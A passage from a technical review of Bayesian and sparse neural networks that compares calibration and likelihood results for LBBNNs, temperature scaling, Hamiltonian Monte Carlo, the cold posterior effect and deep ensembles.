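| Ordinary, strongest penalty (λ = 1) | 1,093 | 90.6 / 90.6 | 0.075 / 0.077 | 0.337 / 0.357 |
| Horseshoe prior | 29,342 | 98.3 / 98.0 | 0.008 / 0.010 | 0.067 / 0.078 |
| Concrete dropout | 90,139 (expected) | 98.4 | 0.010 | 0.086 |
| Laplace-based pruning | 22,608 | 98.1 / 98.0 | 0.004 / 0.013 | 0.060 / 0.068 |

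The LBBNN with flows looks slightly better calibrated by ECE than the ordinary network with the weakest penalty, but its NLL is much worse. The ECE ranges over the ten runs overlap (0.002 to 0.009 for the LBBNN and 0.007 to 0.010 for the ordinary network), while the NLL ranges are well separated (0.118 to 0.155 and 0.043 to 0.061).

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one network classifies 96.7% of the digits correctly and always assigns its first choice a probability of 0.967, with the remainder split equally among the other nine digits. A second network classifies 98.3% correctly and always assigns 0.983. Both have an ECE of zero, but the first has an NLL of 0.218 and the second 0.123. If the second network is slightly underconfident and assigns 0.975 instead, its ECE rises to 0.008, but its NLL rises only to 0.125. Here the 1.6-point difference in accuracy changes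 the NLL about 60 times as much as the calibration error does. The real networks have lower NLLs because they also assign higher probabilities to their first choices on easy digits than on hard ones.

The LBBNN's low ECE is genuine, but its predictions are less informative. The difference between the two ECEs is also small, at 0.003. For comparison, the choice of 10,000 test images alone gives a measured accuracy of 96.7% a standard error of 0.0018.

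The comparison changes when the network is limited to about a thousand weights. Under the strongest L1 penalty, the ordinary network shrinks to that size and becomes a purely linear model with 90.6% accuracy. The LBBNN with flows uses fewer weights and does much better on all three scores. However, an L1 penalty is a weak way to prune an ordinary network to this size. Frankle and Carbin's repeated pruning and retraining was more accurate at a similar size, but Høyheim and colleagues give no calibration figures for it.

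### Small data sets and underconfidence

The LBBNN is less well calibrated than competing Bayesian methods on two smaller problems. The first is classifying breast tumours as malignant or benign, with 512 training cases and 57 test cases. The second is assigning mice to eight experimental groups from protein measurements, with 972 training cases and 108 test cases.

A high ECE can mean overconfidence or underconfidence, and the accuracy often shows which. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a bin with accuracy a can be overconfident by at most 1 − a. Over all bins, overconfidence can contribute at most the overall error rate to the ECE, and any ECE above that must come from underconfidence. The last column of the table applies this bound to the median results with all weights, as if a single run had produced them.

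| Data set | Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Least possible share of ECE from underconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | LBBNN, mean-field | 96.5 | 0.142 | 0.206 | 0.107 |
| Breast cancer | LBBNN, flows | 96.5 | 0.153 | 0.220 | 0.118 |
| Breast cancer | Ordinary, L1 | 98.2 | 0.226 | 0.296 | 0.208 |
| Breast cancer | Horseshoe prior | 93.0 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Mouse proteins | LBBNN, mean-field | 99.1 | 0.072 | 0.203 | 0.063 |
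| Mouse proteins | LBBNN, flows | 97.2 | 0.053 | 0.340 | 0.025 |
| Mouse proteins | Ordinary, L1 | 99.1 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Mouse proteins | Horseshoe prior | 99.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Mouse proteins | Concrete dropout | 99.1 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0 |

On the breast cancer data, the three other Bayesian methods have ECEs between 0.044 and 0.060, compared with 0.142 for the LBBNN. With only 57 cases, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a nonzero ECE by chance. If it gave 45 cases a confidence of 0.98 and the other 12 a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would average about 0.03. The other methods' ECEs are therefore hardly evidence of miscalibration, but the LBBNN's is too large to dismiss as chance.

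The ordinary network has the highest ECE on the breast cancer data, although it classifies 56 of the 57 tumours correctly and the LBBNNs typically 55. Nearly all of its ECE is underconfidence. A likely cause is the L1 penalty, which removes some weights and shrinks the rest. Smaller weights give smaller scores, and therefore probabilities nearer to one half. The ordinary network is also underconfident on simulated data with a curved boundary between two classes. It is right on about 99.3% of those cases and has an ECE of 0.032, of which at least 0.025 must be underconfidence. Both LBBNNs are right on 99.8%, with an ECE of 0.004. These results are a fair criticism of L1-penalised training, but they are weak evidence that single networks in general need Bayesian averaging.

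On the mouse data, the LBBNN with flows has a lower ECE than the ordinary network but more than four times its NLL. An NLL of 0.340 over 108 cases gives a total loss of 36.7. If each of the 105 correct cases contributes 0.07, the three errors contribute about 29 in total, so in a typical error the LBBNN gave the true group a probability below one in 10,000. Three such cases barely affect ECE. The LBBNN can therefore be underconfident about most mice and confidently wrong about a few.

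Before pruning, the Laplace-based network predicts the mouse data perfectly, with an ECE and NLL of zero to three decimals. After pruning, its accuracy falls to 94.0%, its ECE rises to 0.096 and its NLL rises to 0.252. The sparse LBBNN with a mean-field approximation does better than the pruned network, with an accuracy of 99.1%, an ECE of 0.062 and an NLL of 0.185, and it uses 140 weights instead of 1,931. The horseshoe network keeps 543 weights and has a still lower ECE of 0.005.

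The remaining data sets favour neither side consistently. On photographs of happy, surprised and neutral faces, the fully connected LBBNNs use 24 weights and have ECEs of 0.023 to 0.024, about the same as the ordinary network's 0.025. However, they classify 58% to 60% of the faces correctly, compared with 62% for the ordinary network and 68% for the horseshoe network. Concrete dropout is badly overconfident on these photographs, with an ECE of 0.210. Its NLL is 1.279, which is worse than the 1.099 from giving each of the three expressions a probability of one third.

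For predicting the age of abalone, a regression problem, Høyheim and colleagues replace ECE with the pinball loss, which measures the error in predicted quantiles, so lower is better. The mean-field LBBNN scores 0.73 with 25 weights. The ordinary network scores 0.78 with all its weights and 0.74 after the smallest are removed. The three competing Bayesian methods score 0.71 or 0.72 with all their weights, so the LBBNN's main advantage on this problem is its small size.

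### Full averaging against the median model

The prediction rules can also be compared on calibration, using the two columns for each LBBNN. Høyheim and colleagues fitted fully connected LBBNNs to the four real classification problems above and also fitted convolutional versions to the faces and digits, giving twelve fitted models with both scores.

Full averaging has the lower NLL in four of the twelve comparisons, and the median probability model has the lower NLL in the other eight, including those for all four digit models. The median probability model also has the lower ECE more often, in six comparisons against three for full averaging, with three ties. Most differences are small. One of the clearer ones is for the convolutional LBBNNs on the digits, where the median probability model lowers the ECE from 0.006 and 0.009 to 0.003.

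This conflicts with the claim, which Høyheim and colleagues attribute to Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, that accounting for uncertainty about the configuration improves calibration. One possible reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which worsens calibration if the network is already underconfident. The mean-field LBBNN's results on the mouse data fit this explanation, since its ECE is 0.072 under full averaging and 0.062 for the median probability model. Another possible reason is that full averaging used too few draws. The number is not stated, but if it was small, more draws would lower the NLL of full averaging, perhaps by enough to reverse some of the results.

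### Temperature scaling

Ordinary networks have a much cheaper remedy for both kinds of miscalibration. Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues examined in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), divides all the scores by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the score for class k. The user trains the network as usual, then chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled data kept out of training. For example, a network might give three classes scores of 3, 1 and 0.

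| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a temperature above 1 and underconfidence with a temperature below 1. It does not change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. It adds one parameter to the network and almost no computation.

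The breast cancer results show how much such a correction might achieve. The ordinary network has the worst ECE but also the highest median area under the ROC curve, 0.999. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant tumour receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen benign one. The network therefore ranks the tumours almost perfectly, but its probabilities are too close to 0.5. A temperature of 0.3 would change a probability of 0.75 to 0.975, whereas averaging over more configurations would tend to move it closer to 0.5.

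Temperature scaling has limits that averaging does not share. For two classes, it keeps the order of all cases by confidence. If a user adjusts the confidence threshold so that the network classifies a fixed number of cases, it classifies the same ones before and after scaling. Averaging can change the order by lowering confidence mainly where the draws disagree. A single temperature also cannot correct both underconfidence and overconfidence in the same network. For the LBBNN with flows on the mouse data, a temperature below 1 would improve the underconfident correct predictions but make the few overconfident errors worse. Temperature scaling also needs labelled data that training has not used, which is a serious drawback when there are only 569 tumours.

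Høyheim and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no temperature scaling. But they did not scale any of the other methods, so their results compare the LBBNN with ordinary networks that lack a standard correction requiring little computation. A fair comparison would tune one temperature for the single network and another for the averaged predictions, using the same held-out data, and then compare NLL on new cases. Any remaining advantage of averaging would have to come from better information about which predictions are likely to be wrong.

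### A sparse network on top of a vision transformer

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. In an appendix, Høyheim and colleagues attach an LBBNN to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and only the small network on top, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, has switches. The task is to classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

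| LBBNN on the transformer | Accuracy, full averaging | Accuracy, median model | ECE, full averaging | ECE, median model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 90.7% | 92.4% | 0.204 | 0.068 |
| Flows | 95.1% | 75.4% | 0.046 | 0.051 |

The two approximations fail in opposite ways. With the mean-field approximation, full averaging is less accurate than the median probability model and has three times its ECE. Because the error rate is 9.3%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.093 of that ECE, so at least 0.111 comes from underconfidence. Averaging apparently makes the predictions this underconfident because the draws vary so much.

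With flows, the median probability model loses almost 20 points of accuracy, and its ten runs range from 64.4% to 81.8%. The 0.5 rule may have discarded evidence spread over many weak connections, as in the earlier example of a neuron with 100 of them. The ECE hardly changes because the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, so a user who looked only at ECE would miss the drop.

The experiment does not include an ordinary network on top of the same transformer for comparison. The only other models are convolutional LBBNNs, which reach at most 48% accuracy. Their ECEs are low, between 0.011 and 0.025, but their predictions are again much less useful. The experiment shows that a sparse Bayesian layer can work on top of a large model, but the measured uncertainty does not include uncertainty in the transformer itself. The experiment also does not test whether averaging over sparse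 configurations of the transformer's own weights would improve its calibration.

### Uncertainty about operations

In *Measuring Uncertainty through Bayesian Learning of Deep Neural Network Structure*, Deng, Luo and Zhu (2019) varied whole operations rather than single connections. Their network repeats one building block, called a cell, 12 times. A cell has seven nodes, each a set of feature maps, and every node links to every later one. Each of the 21 links uses one of four operations: a convolution, a convolution that covers a wider area, a plain copy, or nothing. This gives 4^21, or about 4.4 trillion, possible structures.

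The method learns a probability for each operation on each connection. All structures share a single value for each weight, so a prediction averages over structures but not over weights. During training, the choice among operations is soft, as with the soft switches of the LBBNN. Deng and colleagues also reduced the randomness of the structures below the level given by the Bayesian formula, because they suspected that too much variation would keep the shared weights from converging.

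The comparisons include all four combinations of fixed or sampled weights with fixed or sampled structures. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), using 100 draws per prediction for the proposed method.

| Structure | Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed after learning | Fixed | 0.034 | 0.124 |
| Sampled | Fixed | 0.011 | 0.060 |
| Fixed after learning | Sampled | 0.075 | 0.070 |
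| Sampled | Sampled | 0.097 | 0.109 |

With fixed weights, sampling the structure cuts the ECE by two thirds on CIFAR-10 and by half on CIFAR-100. An ordinary DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, had nearly the same error rate on CIFAR-10 (4.89% against 4.98%) and an ECE of 0.029. Unlike the LBBNN's low ECE on the digits, this improvement therefore does not come with a loss of accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout had nearly as low an ECE, at 0.015 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on CIFAR-100. None of the competing methods listed used temperature scaling.

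When the weights are sampled, sampling the structure too worsens the ECE on both data sets. Deng and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about structure is more useful than uncertainty about weights. But their networks with sampled weights fitted the data poorly. A much smaller network, with weights inferred by a newer method, misclassified 28.4% of the images and had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 9.9% and 0.007 for sampled structures. Deng and colleagues suspect that the distributions over the many weights had underfitted. The experiment therefore shows that a distribution over 21 choices was easier to learn than one over thousands of weights, but it doesn't establish that uncertainty about the weights matters less.

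A further test avoids this difficulty. Deng and colleagues drew ten structures from the learned distribution, trained a separate network for each and averaged the predictions, which gave an error rate of 3.96% on CIFAR-10. They then picked one of the ten structures at random, trained ten networks with it and averaged their predictions, which gave an error rate of 4.33%. Varying the structure therefore led to 37 fewer errors on 10,000 images. The evidence is modest because it comes from one group of each kind and one randomly chosen structure, but both groups had ten properly trained networks.

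The later LBBNN results do not show a comparable benefit from varying individual connections, possibly because each change is smaller. Replacing a convolution with a plain copy alters what an entire cell computes, whereas many of the connections in a wide layer are redundant. Deng and colleagues argued for working with structures for a similar reason, as they expected different draws of the weights in an oversized network to give much the same predictions.

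### Selecting whole neurons

*Neural Feature Governance* (Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué, 2026) selects neurons, which are an intermediate level between connections and operations. Each hidden neuron has one switch, which removes all its incoming weights when it is off. The method first prunes an ordinary network repeatedly, then learns an inclusion probability for each remaining neuron. For each layer, it uses these probabilities to compute the distribution of the number of neurons switched on. It then keeps the K neurons with the highest inclusion probabilities, where K is the most probable number.

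This rule can keep neurons in some layers that the 0.5 threshold would empty. If three neurons are each included independently with probability one third, the probability that none is included is 0.30, and the probability that exactly one is included is 0.44. The threshold discards all three, while the new rule keeps one.

On the digits, the procedure keeps 20 of 400 neurons in the first hidden layer and 43 of 400 in the second, and reaches about 97% accuracy. Ekwe and colleagues report an ECE of 0.1005 and call the network overconfident, particularly where its confidence is between 0.2 and 0.6. These statements are inconsistent under the usual definition of ECE, because overconfidence can contribute at most 0.03 when the error rate is 3%. The reported figure would make sense if every bin had the same weight, however few cases it contained, and it should not be compared with the 0.005 that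 the LBBNN with flows achieves on the same data. All the experiments used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Why narrower uncertainty can mislead

Ekwe and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated regression, where the true function and the noise are known. The procedure kept six of the 20 neurons in each of two layers. On average, the aleatoric part of the predicted uncertainty was 1.25 and the epistemic part was 0.039, so doubt about the model made up only 3% of the total. They take this as a sign that noise in the data, rather than the model, limits the predictions.

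The test errors suggest that the network underestimates its epistemic uncertainty. Its root mean squared error was about 1.20, which gives a mean squared error of about 1.44. The noise has a variance of exactly 1, so the remaining 0.44 must come mostly from errors in the learned function. If we read the reported figures as variances, this error is more than ten times the epistemic uncertainty. The network's noise estimate therefore includes part of its own error. An accurate epistemic share would be about 30%.

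Part of the reason is that the final stage of the procedure retrains the selected neurons with a new distribution over the weights but ignores the uncertainty about which neurons to keep. The 95% prediction intervals still contained 93.4% of the test outcomes, because a prediction interval depends on the total uncertainty and the inflated noise estimate made up for most of the missing uncertainty. Good coverage therefore doesn't show that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is right.

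Even in a simple regression, removing a variable narrows the reported uncertainty whether or not the variable matters. Suppose a prediction is the sum of two coefficients that are independent in the posterior, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The epistemic variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and dropping the second coefficient halves it to 0.09. If that coefficient is zero, the narrower figure is correct and the sparse model is better. If it is 0.5, the expected squared error of the prediction rises to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, but the reported variance is still 0.09. A user therefore cannot tell from the reported variance which case applies. Averaging over the configurations with and without the coefficient would retain some of the uncertainty that dropping it removes.

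An analyst can even narrow a model's uncertainty by changing a setting. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) divides a model's parameters into groups and gives each group its own factor for the KL penalty that keeps its distribution near the prior. Ordinary Bayesian inference sets every factor to 1. A smaller factor moves the group's distribution towards the values that best fit the data and concentrates it there, until the result resembles ordinary optimisation. The paper uses a factor near zero for the parameters that let individual weights escape a general pull towards zero, and the networks are then pruned automatically. The same data can thus yield a sparser network and a more concentrated posterior for those parameters, without any new information about them.

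## Evidence from long-run posterior sampling and from ensembles

An average over draws can predict badly because the posterior itself predicts new data poorly, or because the draws do not come from the posterior. Nearly all the experiments described so far draw from a mean-field approximation or something close to it, so they can't separate these causes. A sampler that reaches the posterior removes the second cause. If its averaged predictions are good, the approximation caused the earlier poor predictions, but if they are still poor, the cause is the prior, the likelihood or the averaging.

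### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the negative log of the posterior density. Each iteration gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, each of which requires the gradient over the whole training set. The sampler then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for the error from using finite steps. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

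*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied HMC to networks of realistic size. It used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, to classify small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and a network that reads text in sequence to classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB). The prior on every weight was normal, so every draw was a dense network. HMC needs a smooth density, so it cannot handle a prior that gives a weight positive probability of being exactly zero.

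For each HMC draw, Izmailov and colleagues let the particle travel for π/2 times the prior standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is 1.571 × 0.447 = 0.702. With steps of 0.00001, each draw takes 70,248 gradients. They ran three chains of 290 draws and discarded the first 50 draws of each. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for the ordinary network. Even on 512 of Google's specialised processors, one draw took about an hour. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and do not recommend HMC for practical use.

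The table shows their results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two. Langevin sampling adds noise to ordinary training steps so that the weights keep moving around the posterior, but its samples are somewhat biased.

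| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field approximation | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

HMC's accuracy is 6.2 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The mean-field average achieves about half of that gain, so a study that used it alone would have seriously underestimated what averaging over weights can do here. The deep ensemble achieves about four fifths. HMC classifies 115 more images correctly than the ensemble, a difference of 2.6 standard errors if we treat the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets.

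HMC also had the best likelihood on both photograph datasets and the film reviews, but its calibration was less exceptional. The ordinary network had the worst ECE and was clearly overconfident, while the other methods had similar ECEs. HMC was somewhat underconfident on CIFAR-10, and the deep ensemble and the mean-field approximation were closer to perfect calibration. As with the digit networks in the previous section, the method with the best likelihood was not the best calibrated.

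The individual HMC draws were worse than the ordinary network. For some test images, the probability a chain gave the true class swung between near 1 and near 0, so single draws were often confidently wrong while their average was reasonable. Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging the draws' predictions improves on their mean loss, but here the average also beat the ordinary network.

The ordinary network could have been better, however. Engineers usually also train on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, which is called data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues left it out for every method because it has no clear place in the likelihood, and they used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. Deng and colleagues' DenseNet misclassified fewer than 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, half as many as HMC did with its smaller network. The HMC experiment therefore shows that averaging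 beats a single network under the same restrictions, but an engineer free to choose the architecture and the training data could do better with one network.

### Did the chains explore the whole posterior?

No finite run can prove that a chain has found every important region. A common check, R-hat, compares the variance of a quantity over all chains with its variance within a single chain. It is close to 1 if the chains explore the same regions and larger if they are stuck in different ones. Izmailov and colleagues found values below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. Some individual weights had very large R-hat values, which is not necessarily a problem for prediction, because two chains can arrange the same hidden neurons in different orders and still make the same predictions.

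Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published draws and judged them less favourably. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images. They resampled the draws of one chain to create artificial chains and see how much disagreement the limited number of draws would cause. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of the images. On some kinds of corrupted images, the real chains agreed on fewer than 60%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that each chain missed part of the posterior and that further chains would probably find new regions. Their resampling treats successive draws as independent, so it understates the expected disagreement if the draws are correlated, but this is unlikely to explain the large gap on corrupted images.

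Whatever distribution the 720 HMC draws represent, their average predicted the ordinary test images better than the alternatives, but it is less certain that the exact posterior would give the same predictions. Later work on sampling raises the same concern. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes the most widely used self-tuning version of HMC, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), as unable to sufficiently explore the many separate peaks of these posteriors, and *Position* (2026) describes it as very slow in high dimensions. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) repeats a warning by Chandra and Simmons that chains with poorly converged weights may still predict well, but that their uncertainty estimates are worse.

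Sharma and colleagues also asked whether all the weights need to vary. On small tabular data sets, they trained a network normally, then used HMC to sample only its largest weights and kept the rest fixed. Sampling more weights improved predictions at first, but the benefit then levelled off. With a mean-field approximation and a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying every weight gave worse results than varying none, with an accuracy of 94.7% against 95.6% and an NLL of 0.214 against 0.187. Varying only the last block and the output layer kept the accuracy at 95.6% and lowered the NLL to 0.168. A sparse configuration also varies fewer weights, but it sets the others to zero, whereas Sharma and colleagues kept them at their trained values.

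### Long-run sampling with a spike-and-slab prior

Unlike HMC, the sticky sampler from the second section can sample sparse networks, because it lets weights stay at exactly zero. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* compares it with NUTS on dense networks and with an LBBNN. One task is to predict Boston house prices with two networks, one with 752 parameters and the other with 5,852. Each result is a mean over five train-test splits, and each method averages over 4,000 draws.

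| Method | Prior inclusion probability | Weights at zero, small / larger network | RMSE, small / larger | NLL, small / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, dense | none | none | 2.86 / 2.73 | 2.48 / 2.44 |
| Sticky sampler | 0.3 | 67% / 69% | 2.97 / 2.90 | 2.51 / 2.49 |
| Sticky sampler | 0.1 | 86% / 89% | 3.07 / 2.99 | 2.55 / 2.52 |
| LBBNN | 0.3 | 86% / 88% | 3.27 / 3.62 | 2.61 / 2.72 |

In the larger network, with a prior inclusion probability of 0.3, moving from dense to sparse sampling raises the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 0.17, and replacing the sampler with the mean-field LBBNN raises it by another 0.72. The approximation therefore adds about four times as much error as the sparsity does. The standard errors are about 0.2, but much of that comes from some test sets being harder than others, and every method used the same test sets. The LBBNN also had the larger error on the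 three other tabular data sets in the comparison.

As expected from the duplicate-pixel example, inclusion probabilities fitted with the mean-field approximation can make a network look sparser than it is under its posterior. With the same prior, the sticky sampler leaves about a third of the weights on in an average draw, while the LBBNN leaves only 12% to 14% on.

These networks are tiny, and the sampler moved so slowly on the larger one that the paper does not claim full convergence. On the handwritten digits, where no convergence was expected, the samplers' accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of an ordinary network's. The Boston comparison shows that better draws give better averages, but because it lacks the median probability model, it can't show how much of the improvement a single well-chosen configuration would also achieve.

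### The cold posterior effect

One can move gradually from the full posterior to a single network by raising the posterior density to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Lowering the temperature exaggerates differences in density. For example, if one setting of the weights has four times the density of another at T = 1, it has 4^10, or about a million, times the density at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the setting with the highest density, which is the one that ordinary training with a penalty on large weights is meant to find.

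If the prior and the likelihood are right, T = 1 gives the best expected predictions, by the optimality argument in the third section. But Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that averages at T = 1 predicted worse than one ordinary network, and that cooling the posterior improved them. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect and have long debated what is wrong with the posterior at T = 1.

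Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to data augmentation. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalizing the signals inside the network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Normalization | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Batch | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| Augmented | Filter response | 85.5 | 89.6 |
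| Original only | Batch | 86.9 | 85.2 |
| Original only | Filter response | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Cooling the posterior helps when the training data are augmented but hurts when they are not. A plausible reason is that the altered copies carry information that the likelihood leaves out, so the posterior at T = 1 is too wide. In their own HMC runs on film reviews without augmentation, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the six temperatures tested, from 0.03 to 10, although colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

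Augmentation doesn't fully explain the effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even when the likelihood accounted for augmentation properly. The paper also reviews two other explanations. One is that the likelihood is wrong for curated data. If curators discard ambiguous pictures, for example, the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. The other is that the usual normal prior suits neural networks badly. Using a sampler, Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails could weaken the effect.

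A newer explanation applies even when the model is correct. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that in linear regression the mean-field approximation makes predictions too uncertain for inputs like those in the training data, even though it makes the weights look too certain. In the earlier example, two inputs are always equal in training. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the data might give the weights a posterior precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) with 11 on the diagonal and 10 off it. The best mean-field approximation would then give each weight a variance of 1/11 and ignore the dependence between them.

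| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| (1, −1), unlike training | 2 | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The data determine the sum of the weights well and their difference hardly at all. The exact posterior can represent this, but the mean-field approximation has to give both the same variance. Cooling multiplies the mean-field variances by T, so a temperature of 0.52 corrects the prediction for familiar inputs but makes the prediction for unfamiliar inputs even more overconfident. Odgers and colleagues prove that the mean-field variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never below the exact variance. The gap can grow with the number of weights. With 1,024 inputs that all moved together, the mean-field prediction for a familiar input was almost the same as the prediction made without any data.

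Their evidence on neural networks is preliminary. They trained one small network and one wide network on the same simulated curve, and the wide one's predictions were much less certain where it had data. Sheinkman and Wade saw a more extreme version of this with 1,000 or more hidden neurons and a sigmoid activation, where the mean-field approximation reverted to the prior and failed to fit the curve.

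Cheng and colleagues compared the explanations directly. They combined seven approximation methods with four priors and temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. The choice of prior made little difference, but the results depended heavily on the method. Lowering the temperature improved mean-field approximations markedly and changed groups of networks trained together much less. Even at their best temperature, the mean-field methods were the weakest. The effect appeared without augmentation, so augmentation cannot be its only cause.

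As of late 2026, the approximation looks like a major cause for the methods that are practical to run, but nobody has ruled out the other possible causes. Cheng and colleagues tested only simple priors with fixed widths, none of which allowed exact zeros. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that the temperature hardly affects predictions once the sample is moderately large. Their result assumes that the posterior has already concentrated, which may be far from true for a network with more weights than training examples.

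Part of the LBBNN's underconfidence may have the same origin. With a mean-field LBBNN on top of the vision transformer, full averaging was badly underconfident, and the median probability model had a much lower ECE. Fixing the switches removes variance from the predictions, as cooling does. The median probability model may therefore sometimes beat full averaging because it compensates for an error in the approximation. If so, its advantage would shrink with more accurate draws. This is a conjecture, because Odgers and colleagues' theorem does not cover switches.

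### Are deep ensembles a form of Bayesian averaging?

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of K networks trained separately from different random starts. The networks end up with different weights because the training loss has many low points. No network needs a prior with switches or a distribution over its weights, so building the ensemble only requires repeating ordinary training K times.

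Wilson and Izmailov call ensembling Bayesian because they judge a method by how well it approximates the integral over the posterior. An ensemble replaces the posterior with K equally weighted points, each at a local peak, while a mean-field approximation usually covers the neighbourhood of one peak. If predictions differ between peaks but vary little around each one, the ensemble represents the posterior better than the mean-field approximation does. The HMC comparison supports this view, since the ensemble of 50 agreed with HMC on 91.5% of the test images and the mean-field approximation on 88.8%.

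One argument against treating an ensemble as a Bayesian model average is that nothing in ordinary training makes it reach a peak in proportion to the posterior probability around it, and weighting the members equally does not correct for this. Each member is also a single point, so the ensemble omits the posterior's spread around each peak. In the linear regression above, the posterior has only one peak, so fifty separately trained models would be identical. Their predictions would have zero variance at the input (1, −1), where the exact variance is 2, and adding more models would not change this. The HMC results also weaken the assumption that diverse predictions require separate, isolated peaks, because a single chain produced draws with diverse predictions even though it is very unlikely to jump between such peaks.

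A modified ensemble can meet part of this objection. D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed training the networks together, with an extra force that pushes them apart, derived so that a large ensemble approximates the posterior instead of collapsing onto its peaks. Cheng and colleagues found that such ensembles predicted best among the methods they tested, often matching or beating an ordinary network. An ordinary ensemble lacks this force, so it only sometimes approximates the Bayesian average. An ensemble's success therefore shows that averaging different networks works, which Jensen's inequality already makes likely, but it gives little support for using the posterior to choose them.

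### Adding local uncertainty to an ensemble

If an ensemble covers the peaks and a Bayesian approximation covers the area around one peak, combining them should work better than using either alone. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), using two photograph collections, film-review sentences and a molecular-property data set. They trained each network 30 times and then fitted a distribution around each solution. They formed ensembles of up to 20 members, with and without these distributions, and drew 200 samples per prediction.

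SWAG continues training and fits a normal distribution to the path the weights take. SWA uses only the centre of that path, so it has no local spread. The Laplace methods fit a distribution to only the last layer's weights, and one of them refines that distribution with a normalizing flow. The table shows each method's average rank on test log-likelihood, from 1 (best) to 5.

| Ensemble members | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
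|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace with flow | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

With one solution, local uncertainty clearly helped, and the ordinary network came last. With ten or more members, the order was nearly reversed. The ordinary ensemble also had the best average rank on ECE, 2.0 with ten members and 2.2 with twenty, while the methods differed little in accuracy. Ranks do not show how large the differences are, and a few of the Bayesian ensembles stayed slightly ahead on the molecular data.

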